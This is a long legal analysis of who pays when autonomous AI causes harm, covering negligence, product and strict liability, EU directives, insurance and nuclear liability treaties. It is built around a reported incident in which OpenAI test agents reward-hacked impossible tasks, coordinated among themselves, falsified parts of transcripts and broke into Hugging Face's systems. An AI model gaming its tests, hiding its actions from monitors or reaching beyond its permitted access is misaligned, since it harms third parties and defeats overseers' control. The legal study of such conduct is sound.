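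Hand's formula, which treats a developer as negligent if the burden of taking precautions was less than the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, works less well for the machines that worry people most. If the harm is the end of civilisation, even a tiny probability of it outweighs almost any burden. A judge would have to hold that building the machine was negligent in itself, or else abandon the formula.

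A breach may be easier to prove than the complexity of the software suggests. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge carmakers by their policies, their decisions to release a model and its accident record. Courts do not need to understand every step inside an AI model, just as they do not need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. Sometimes the accident itself is enough to show carelessness. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court inferred carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of windows. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior applies the same reasoning to a driverless car that runs a red light.

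Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a breach from any clear malfunction of this kind, so the claimant would not need an expert to identify the developer's mistake. OpenAI might object that the agents did not malfunction, since they were being tested on breaking into computers, but the test did not include Hugging Face's computers.

A claimant who has to prove more than that the accident happened will find the proof expensive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what outsiders would need to find the cause: the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data. An American court can order a company to hand over evidence before trial, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Courts in many other countries have weaker powers of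 this kind.

The records may also need checking. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs its monitors receive. A court would probably want an independent expert to determine whether the records had been altered.

### Foreseeable harm

Asaro considers foreseeability the weak point of existing law. Courts ask whether the maker knew of a danger, whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it, or whether normal practice in the industry would have revealed it. A machine that learns from its surroundings may do things its designers could not feasibly have foreseen. If it keeps learning after release, its behaviour also depends on data they never saw.

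Liability depends heavily on how precisely a court describes the harm. In a 1963 House of Lords case, a boy had climbed into an unattended manhole in Edinburgh where workmen had left paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, and the boy was severely burned. The court held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, and the way they came about did not need to be foreseeable.

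Probably no one at OpenAI predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack Hugging Face. But the harm looks more foreseeable if the court describes it as agents leaving a test and entering other people's systems. In May, agents in training had used Hugging Face passwords that they found on the internet and had set up a repository on its site. OpenAI may have connected these events only afterwards, but its own systems had produced the evidence.

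The cause of the behaviour was also already known. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem and cites its own work on it from a decade earlier. The test's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A careful tester could have expected a persistent agent with an impossible task to look for a way round it. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events, a description that would help a defendant argue that it was unforeseeable.

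### Causation and damage

Hugging Face could easily show that the agents caused the damage, because its own investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems. It would also have to show that the damage would not have happened if OpenAI had taken proper care. Law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. For example, if a developer carelessly skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous advice, the victim must prove that the test would have revealed the fault and led the developer to fix it or withhold the model.

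The July case illustrates the difficulty. If Hugging Face argued that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, OpenAI could reply that it shut down the store on 5 July and blocked the flaws it knew about, and that new agents still found another way out. Hugging Face would have a stronger case against the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Staff knew by then that agents had used the store to exchange messages and had taken it over, yet the new tests again gave agents access to a shared store. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, they could not have worked together.

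Hugging Face might also complain about the missing safeguards. OpenAI later found that the settings of its ordinary products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might have been enough, but METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so with so few the attack might never have started.

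Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates the courts' willingness to relax the rules of proof. In 1998 an American appeals court considered the case of a woman who fell fatally ill after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The judge reasoned that if an act is careless because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. Judges also tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. This leniency would help Hugging Face more than it would help the victim of a developer that had made one small mistake.

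OpenAI could instead argue that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation between any carelessness on its part and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument when another person freely and deliberately does the harm, but the agents are not persons in law. If their decisions broke the chain, nobody would answer for the harm. Asaro calls this causal agency without legal agency. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has passed a statute that stops defendants from pleading the AI's autonomy as a defence. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

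Hugging Face would also have to quantify its loss. A court might reduce the award because flaws in Hugging Face's own systems had helped the agents. If the loss were $5 million and Hugging Face bore 20% of the fault, it would receive $4 million in most American states. It could also sue the maker of the software store, but a supplier is not careless just because its program has an undiscovered flaw. Customers whose private data the agents copied might have claims against both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

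### Defective products

Product liability would be of little use to Hugging Face. In American law it covers harm from products that have been sold or distributed, and OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, compensates only natural persons, not companies.

A person injured by a commercial chatbot or robot has better prospects, although American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. The claimant must also identify a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc. This definition hardly fits a model whose behaviour comes from training, because no blueprint specifies what it should do in each situation. For a design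 defect, courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, or whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. A product can also be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan observes that much of this inquiry is close to negligence, even though lawyers call product liability "strict".

The European directive expressly covers software and AI. Judges must take account of a product's ability to keep learning, and they can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. However, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states can limit this "development risk" defence.

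The defence is narrower than its wording suggests. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar clause in the previous directive and held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A company that sold a model prone to reward hacking therefore could not plead ignorance of a problem that researchers had discussed for ten years.

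The defence is stronger when the fault really is new. Outsiders can study a drug or a car after its release, but only the developer can examine an unreleased model. If the developer does not look for faults, there may be no knowledge of them anywhere. The defence is therefore most likely to succeed for the most advanced machines, and a developer may weaken its own defence by investigating thoroughly.

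### Harm from a machine that is usually right

Some machines may do harm even though they have no defect and nobody was careless. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr use the term "expert robots" for machines with a better record than the average human expert. Their main example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was later adapted for hospitals. Programmers could understand Watson's code and still not predict its answers, because the program drew on a vast and changing body of text. Millar and Kerr regard this unpredictability as a feature of the design because it gives such machines their advantage over people.

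Watson did not become the medical expert that Millar and Kerr imagined, and IBM sold its Watson Health data business in 2022, but their argument does not depend on Watson. Doctors are supposed to choose the treatment that the evidence favours. If the evidence favours the robot's judgment, a doctor who overrules it in an emergency, with no time to compare reasons, is choosing the option less likely to be right. Millar and Kerr call it moral luck if the doctor turns out to be right, because the good result does not justify the decision.

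In a hypothetical case, a robot is right nine times in ten and a doctor seven times in ten. If their mistakes are independent, 100 patients divide as follows.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Robot wrong** | 7 | 3 |

A hospital that always follows the robot spares 27 patients a mistake that the doctor would have made. It also harms seven whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly, and those seven are the most likely to sue. In an ordinary case, the doctor would explain the diagnosis and other doctors would criticise it. But the robot's diagnosis may be impossible to explain, in which case the hospital can only cite the robot's record. Millar and Kerr doubt that a court could easily decide what standard of care to apply.

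The record may well be enough to defeat a negligence claim. The seven patients would then receive no compensation, just like the patient of a careful human doctor who makes a reasonable mistake. But no witness can explain the robot's mistake, which makes it harder to tell whether the error was reasonable or careless.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the maker or operator usually meets these conditions. When a machine learns its own rules from experience, neither can predict what it will do, and both lose part of their control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

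Asaro compares a learning machine to a growing child. Parents may be liable for what a small child does, but usually not for what an adult child does, because the adult can answer in court. A machine can move beyond its maker's control without ever becoming legally responsible itself. Asaro sees drawbacks in banning autonomous machines, in accepting the losses and in making producers pay for every loss. He hopes for a new account of agency and liability but does not yet offer one.

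Chinen (2016) argues in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* that the grounds for blaming any person for a machine's acts weaken as the machine decides more for itself. Courts are uneasy about holding people liable merely because they are associated with whatever did the harm. Chinen thinks courts will have to accept more of this associative responsibility, or makers, owners and users will increasingly escape legal responsibility.

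The July case does not closely fit Matthias's responsibility gap. OpenAI could not predict each move its agents made, but it chose the test, the safeguards and the network, and it could have stopped the machines at any time. The case would fit better if a few facts were different.

### Machines that rewrite themselves or build others

Suppose the research model had altered its own program during the test and the altered version had attacked Hugging Face. A claim about the original design would be difficult, because the faulty version was not the one OpenAI built. In many American product cases, the claimant must show that the defect existed when the product left the seller. The European directive is better suited because it takes account of a product's ability to learn and covers changes that the manufacturer still controls.

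In negligence, Hugging Face would challenge OpenAI's decision to let the model alter itself. It would ask whether OpenAI had limited the changes, kept a copy of each version and tested the new one before giving it access to anything important. Without those copies, it might be impossible to reconstruct the version that did the damage, so self-alteration is a greater problem for the evidence than for the concept of fault.

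Suppose that the research model had designed a successor, which designed another, and that a later generation attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI's engineers had approved and started each generation, each approval would have been a separate decision, and a court could examine the latest one. Something faintly similar happened on 19 July, when agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software store, although a person had started both sets of tests.

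The case is harder when each machine produces the next with no person involved. Suppose the engineers carelessly introduced a flaw into the original machine, and each generation has an 80% chance of passing it on to the next. The chance that the flaw survives is 0.8³, or about 51%, after three steps and 0.8⁴, or about 41%, after four. A claimant in a civil case must usually show that an allegation is more likely than not to be true. On these invented figures, by the fourth step the claimant could no longer prove that the engineers' flaw was still present, let alone that it had caused the harm.

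Hugging Face could avoid that calculation by arguing instead that OpenAI should not have let machines design machines without supervision. Every later generation would be a result of that decision, however the flaw arose. OpenAI would have to persuade the court that leaving the process unsupervised was reasonable, or that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. If a later generation had escaped and kept multiplying for years, courts might regard the original decision as too remote a cause, but no settled rule determines when.

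### Public weights and altered copies

Suppose instead that OpenAI had published the research model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and that strangers had removed its safeguards and one of them had used it against Hugging Face. In this case a human deliberately caused the harm and is the obvious defendant, but Hugging Face may never find out who it was.

The victim of such an attack could sue OpenAI for publishing the weights, but would have to show that the misuse was foreseeable and that publication was an unreasonable risk. The victim would also have to prove which model the attacker had used. Ramakrishnan warns that this requirement rewards companies that let everyone download their models, which is the riskier kind of release. If a company keeps its model on its own computers, it can log what users do with it, and a victim may be able to use those logs to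 prove a case against the company. The company has no such logs when users download the model. A court hearing a negligence claim can partly correct this by treating a dangerous release as careless.

American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that harmed some of their daughters decades later. The daughters often could not find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A court could divide the damages for an AI attack among the publishers of open models in the same way, but the comparison is poor because the companies had all made the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do and in how well their safeguards resist removal.

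The European directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, so the person who removed the safeguards might be liable. That person may have little money, but in many legal systems the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of several liable parties and will choose the richest. Asaro predicts that manufacturers facing this risk would stop customers from modifying their machines, which would hold back the hobbyists and open-source programmers who have produced many useful inventions.

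### Developers who knew the risk

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In a 2021 paper, he argues that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, and that new technology does not rule them all out. Lawyers can make a simpler reply to Matthias. The developer may not control what the machine does on a given day, but it decided to build the machine, to give it certain powers and to test or sell it. If the developer knew that it could not predict the result, it had a reason to take greater care.

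Developers also publish safety documents that describe how their models evade monitoring or cheat in tests. In its report on the July attack, OpenAI told other organisations to assume that groups of AI agents would become a near-term threat. According to eNCA, three of Anthropic's models had also broken into outside websites during tests. A laboratory that suffers a similar escape next year will therefore find it difficult to argue that it was unforeseeable.

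The reply works well against OpenAI in the July case, where the warnings were specific and the company could have acted on them. It works less well when the warning is vague. If a company says only that advanced AI might one day cause a catastrophe, a judge can infer little from this about which precaution it should have taken at a given time. Foreseeing a risk is also not enough for negligence. Surgeons and airlines foresee fatal accidents every year, but they are negligent only if they take unreasonable risks.

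Using warnings as evidence also has a drawback. Ramakrishnan fears that the prospect of liability will discourage developers from investigating dangers and telling the public about them, although society depends heavily on them to do both. He concludes that courts cannot solve this problem by changing liability rules, and that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check developers' work in advance.

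The reply also does not help the victim of a careful developer. If OpenAI had isolated its agents properly, responded to every alarm and still lost control of them through a flaw that nobody could have found, a negligence claim by Hugging Face would fail, and Hugging Face would bear the loss unless the law imposed strict liability.

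## Strict liability and the limit of what a developer can pay

Under strict liability, a person who causes harm must pay for it even if nobody can show carelessness. English judges set out an early version in the 1860s, after water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke into disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent contractors and knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay. American courts apply the same idea to activities they call abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it injures a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

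Under a widely used American test, strict liability applies to an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is not in common use. Driving does not meet the test, even though it kills far more people than blasting does, because nearly everyone drives.

### What the claimant no longer has to prove

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July break-in, much of the trial would concern what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and 5 July. Under strict liability, that knowledge would not matter. Causation would also be simpler to prove, because Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's tests caused its loss, not that a particular mistake in running them did. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim would no longer have to prove what the test would have revealed.

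Strict liability matters most for machines that nobody controls. If each machine builds the next, for example, a claimant would no longer have to trace the engineers' original flaw through the generations. Proving that the latest machine descended from the developer's first could be enough, and the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Matthias's responsibility gap would remain in that nobody could be blamed for the harm, but the victim could claim compensation from the developer.

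Under strict liability, someone harmed by an altered open-weight model would still have to prove whose model it was. The law must also cover the type of loss, and the American test refers to physical harm. Hugging Face's lost secrets and staff time might again not be covered unless a legislature added them.

### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts already have the doctrine they need. "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous, and Porcaro holds that no precaution can eliminate the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. He mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. This suggests that the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's laboratory,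 although trying to break into a system is different from escaping.

A defendant could cite a 1990 American appeal decision that refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. OpenAI could likewise argue that proper isolation would have prevented the July attack, but this would come close to admitting negligence. It could also argue that AI is in common use. Hugging Face would answer that millions of people use AI models but very few organisations train and test the most advanced ones.

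Courts may soon have to decide who is liable for what autonomous AI does. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic regards this liability as an open legal question.

### Aguirre's scheme

Legislators could settle the question without waiting for a judge. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that they declare it abnormally dangerous to create or operate an AI system that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks fault is the wrong basis for liability because nobody fully understands how these systems work and many parties may help to build one.

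Liability under his scheme would be joint and several as well as strict. The victim could collect the whole sum from any responsible party, and the responsible parties would have to divide it among themselves. If the developer were bankrupt, a cloud company that hosted the system might have to pay everything.

Executives and board members would also be personally liable, but only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre wants them to face personal consequences because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in sums too small to matter to the largest companies. Personal liability would bring back the disputes about fault that strict liability avoids, since an executive who approved a careful test that went wrong would not be liable.

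Aguirre also lists "safe harbours", conditions under which a developer returns to ordinary liability, which in the United States is based on fault.

| Safe harbour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Small | The system uses less computing power than a threshold at least ten times below Aguirre's proposed legal limits. His limit for training starts at 10²⁷ operations. |
| Weak | It performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks. |
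| Narrow | Its developer designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. |
| Passive | Even after modest changes, it can do very little without direct human involvement. |
| Controllable | Its developer can prove that it is safe, or a risk analysis finds a negligible expected harm. |

To use a safe harbour, the developer would give an agency or an accredited auditor a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the condition. For a small system, a credible estimate of its computing power would be enough.

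The research model in the July attack would probably have fallen under strict liability, since it could do many kinds of task by itself and was skilled at breaking into computers. Aguirre's rule covers training and operation, so it would not matter that OpenAI never sold the model. The rule would not cover most expert machines. A surgical robot, for example, is narrow, so people it injured would still have to prove fault or a defect. Aguirre suggests regulators should watch an expert virology system closely even if it is narrow and passive, but his safe harbours would still exempt its developer from strict liability. An auditor's mistake could also hurt victims, because a developer whose safety case was wrongly approved would be liable only for its own faults.

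Aguirre hopes that companies facing this liability would not build the most dangerous systems until they could make them controllable. He would also let judges halt work that clearly endangers the public.

### The European directives

The European Union has chosen a milder kind of strict liability. Under its revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant need not prove fault but must still prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them. The rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union corrected from 9 December in its *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

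Several provisions make a defect easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose its evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for work. If a faulty AI program wiped a freelance photographer's computer, she could claim for her family pictures but not for her clients'.

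A company can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the Union for the first time, so a model that stayed inside an American laboratory would not have been put into service, even if its agents damaged computers in Europe.

The member states must write these rules into their own laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so less than four months before the deadline. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). National laws will also differ, because Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany generally does. A developer that sold a model with an undetectable defect might therefore have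 to compensate a victim in Finland but not one in Germany.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the machine did. But claimants would still have had to establish fault, so reviving the proposal would not introduce strict liability.

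Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover testing and development. She said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The AI Act regulates what developers must do beforehand, but it does not itself compensate anyone. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes the concern behind the calls for new rules, which is that European businesses lack full protection when large AI companies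 run experiments that could harm them.

Some governments are acting alone. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts presume causation in AI cases, as Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains. The Law Commission in the UK has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

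### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Even the richest developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough disaster.

Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $100 million. If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability is only $1 million. Other people bear the remaining $99 million of expected harm, however strict the law is.

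The economist Steven Shavell modelled how limited assets affect the precautions people take, and *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies his model to AI. Let x be the developer's spending on safety, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident, h the harm and y the developer's assets. Society is best off if the developer minimises x + p(x)h. But a developer with assets smaller than the harm minimises x + p(x)y, because it cannot lose more than it owns. It stops spending when another dollar on safety would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar, although that dollar might save other people far more.

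Suppose the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is $1,000 divided by the spending on safety. The developer would then do best to spend $10 million on safety, although spending $100 million would be best for society.

| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | $1.01 billion |
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $101 million | $200 million |

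The developer saves $90 million on safety but makes the disaster ten times as likely. Giving the machine legal personality would not help, because a machine with few assets could not pay either. The 2021 article advises against it.

The revised European directive prohibits companies and member states from limiting liability, but victims can recover little from an insolvent company. Member states may compensate these victims from special funds, but they do not have to.

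### Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes making developers pay earlier, when their machines cause smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. On top of compensation for the victim's loss, the court would award punitive damages for the larger risk that the developer took with other people's lives and property.

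The size of the award depends on how often such smaller accidents happen. In the example where the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the law must add $99 million to the developer's expected liability. If a related smaller accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the court must charge $99 billion each time one happens, because $99 billion divided by 1,000 is $99 million. The developer's total expected liability is then $100 million, which equals the expected harm.

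| Chance of smaller accident | Punitive damages needed per accident | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9.9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $99 billion | Only if the victim's own loss is no more than $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $990 billion | No |

If the chance of the smaller accident is 1 in 10,000, the developer could pay at most $100 billion after it, which adds no more than $10 million to its expected liability. The developer would still bear only about a tenth of the risk it creates. Weil's method therefore works best for dangers that are often preceded by smaller accidents. A machine that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction might cause no smaller accident, so the court would have no reason to charge the developer anything.

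A developer might also reduce the risk of smaller accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a new filter halves the chance of the smaller accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but has no effect on the chance of the catastrophe. If the court kept charging $99 billion per accident, the filter would still save the developer $49.5 million in expected damages. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of his online post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the accident and the catastrophe are linked, so that measures aimed at both save the developer the most.

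A court would still need to estimate the catastrophe's probability, and nobody has accident records from which to calculate it. If the probability of a smaller accident were 1 in 1,000, a jury that put the catastrophe's probability at 1 in a million would award $9.9 billion, while one that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $990 billion.

Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, an award of $99 billion would be 19,800 times its loss. Courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce such awards. In 1992, Germany's highest civil court declined to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. An international version of Weil's scheme would require states to accept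 a remedy that many of them reject.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could increase the money available to victims. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophic accidents and capping their liability, an arrangement borrowed from nuclear power.

If the developer in the example had to buy $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium, before the insurer's own costs, would be $10 million, ten times the developer's uninsured expected liability of $1 million. The developer would also pay before anything went wrong. Trout considers this important because of the "winner's curse", the idea that the developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A company that thinks a disaster is impossible will ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but it would still have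 to pay the premium.

Insurance can also make a developer careless, since somebody else pays for the damage. An insurer can counter this only by observing the developer's precautions and charging more when they are poor. Trout expects insurers to send inspectors, fund safety research and press for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. If cover were compulsory and only one insurer offered it, a developer that disliked the insurer's advice could not switch to another. But to set a reasonable price, an insurer would need access to material that developers guard closely, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

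The insurance industry's capital also limits what a developer can pay. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital, and most of it already backed risks such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Even $1 trillion of cover would meet only a tenth of a $10 trillion loss. Trout would have governments take on losses too large for private insurers to cover.

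Weil's own framework includes insurance. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk describes a version that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the developer in the example had $1 trillion of cover, the gap would shrink to $90 million, and at a probability of 1 in 10,000 the award would be $900 billion, which the insurance could pay. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so a legislature would have to change that rule.

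Compulsory insurance helps victims most if they can claim directly from the insurer. The Italian decree allows this, which could spare an injured person in Rome from having to pursue a bankrupt developer in another country.

### When nobody is left to sue

The figures so far apply only if someone survives to bring a claim. If a machine caused human extinction, there would be no claimant, court or insurer, so the developer's expected liability for that outcome would be zero, however large its assets.

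Weil's punitive damages could still apply, because courts would collect them after smaller accidents, but the developer may be unable to pay them. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the loss of eight billion lives comes to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected harm of $80 billion. If the smaller accidents have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the court would have to charge $80 trillion for each, or 800 times what the developer can pay. The developer could pay in full only if the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 800 million.

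Developers would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason to avoid one that does not depend on courts. But this motivates only developers who believe the danger is real, and because of the winner's curse, those in the lead may not believe it.

Lawyers disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard it as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. His case is strongest for accidents that a developer or its insurer can pay for. For the largest risks, Aguirre himself says liability is not the right mechanism, and the 2021 article also concludes that the law must set safety rules in advance.

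### Useful machines and small firms

Critics of strict liability fear that it would deter useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its machine does but receive only part of the benefit. For example, the hospital robot makes ten mistakes per 100 patients, while the doctor makes 30. If each mistake costs a patient $100,000, a hospital strictly liable for the robot would owe $1 million for every 100 patients. A hospital that used the doctor would owe nothing if the doctor was not negligent. The hospital would therefore have a financial reason to choose the doctor, even though the doctor harms more patients.

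Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems would remove that incentive, but the seven patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly would again have to prove fault. A legislature could avoid both problems by applying the same rule to doctors and robots, or by compensating all patients from a common fund.

Aguirre wants developers of the most general and autonomous systems to hold back, so he would not count deterrence as a drawback. The objection that liability deters developers is stronger if one of these systems would bring great benefits, such as new medicines, that its developer could not fully charge for. Trout gives benefits of this kind as a reason to keep insurance affordable.

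Without compulsory insurance, strict liability may favour small firms, although critics say it favours large ones. A start-up that can pay $100 million faces an expected liability of $1,000 for the same 1 in 100,000 disaster, compared with $1 million for a developer that can pay $100 billion. The start-up has less to lose, so it can be more reckless. A large company could exploit this by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law also made the parent company liable.

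The objection is stronger if insurance is compulsory, because the start-up and the giant would need the same cover for the same risk, and the premium would take a larger share of the start-up's money. Trout accepts that liability creates barriers for newcomers, but he cites research suggesting that the industry will tend towards monopoly anyway. Weil's version would be easier on most small firms, because a start-up with a weak model would need little insurance. But a start-up whose model was as dangerous as OpenAI's would need as much cover as OpenAI, because it could cause as much harm.

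## Liability treaties for nuclear, space and oil accidents as models

Between 1960 and 1972, states agreed on treaties that set out who would pay for nuclear, oil tanker and spacecraft accidents, which could cost more than the responsible company owned. Under all of these treaties, one party must pay for harm to outsiders even if nobody proves it was careless. The nuclear and oil treaties also require insurance, and most of them provide more money when the insurance runs out.

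### Nuclear accidents

Suppose a reactor in France leaks and the fallout ruins a farmer's crops in Belgium. Both countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, whose sixteen members are mostly in western Europe. The farmer must prove that the leak caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim only from the company that operates the reactor, even if another company's faulty valve caused the leak. Lawyers call this rule channelling. She would normally have to sue in France, because the courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims. She would have the same rights there as a French farmer.

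The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) describes three layers of compensation. The operator is liable for at least €700 million and must have insurance or other security for the amount that national law requires. If the damage is greater, France pays up to €500 million. The members of a companion treaty, the Brussels Supplementary Convention, then jointly contribute up to €300 million, bringing the total to €1.5 billion. For damage of €1.4 billion, the operator would pay €700 million, France €500 million and the members together €200 million.

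These sums date only from 2022. Until then, the operator's minimum liability under the treaty was worth about €6 million. Victims now also have 30 years instead of ten to claim for injury or death, which matters because radiation can cause cancer decades later.

Many other countries belong to the Vienna Convention of 1963, which had 48 parties in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). It follows the same principles but has no shared fund. Its original minimum liability limit was $5 million at the 1963 price of gold. A 1997 protocol, which far fewer states have joined, raised the minimum to 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR). The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account and was worth about $1.44 in mid-2026.

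The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, also adopted in 1997, is open to every state. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the country where the reactor stands must make at least SDR 300 million available. If that is not enough, all members pay into a shared fund. More than 90% of the fund comes from countries with nuclear power, in proportion to their capacity, and half is reserved for victims outside the reactor's country. Before the UK joined in January 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) estimated that the fund would hold about £120 million per accident, of which the UK would pay £6.6 million.

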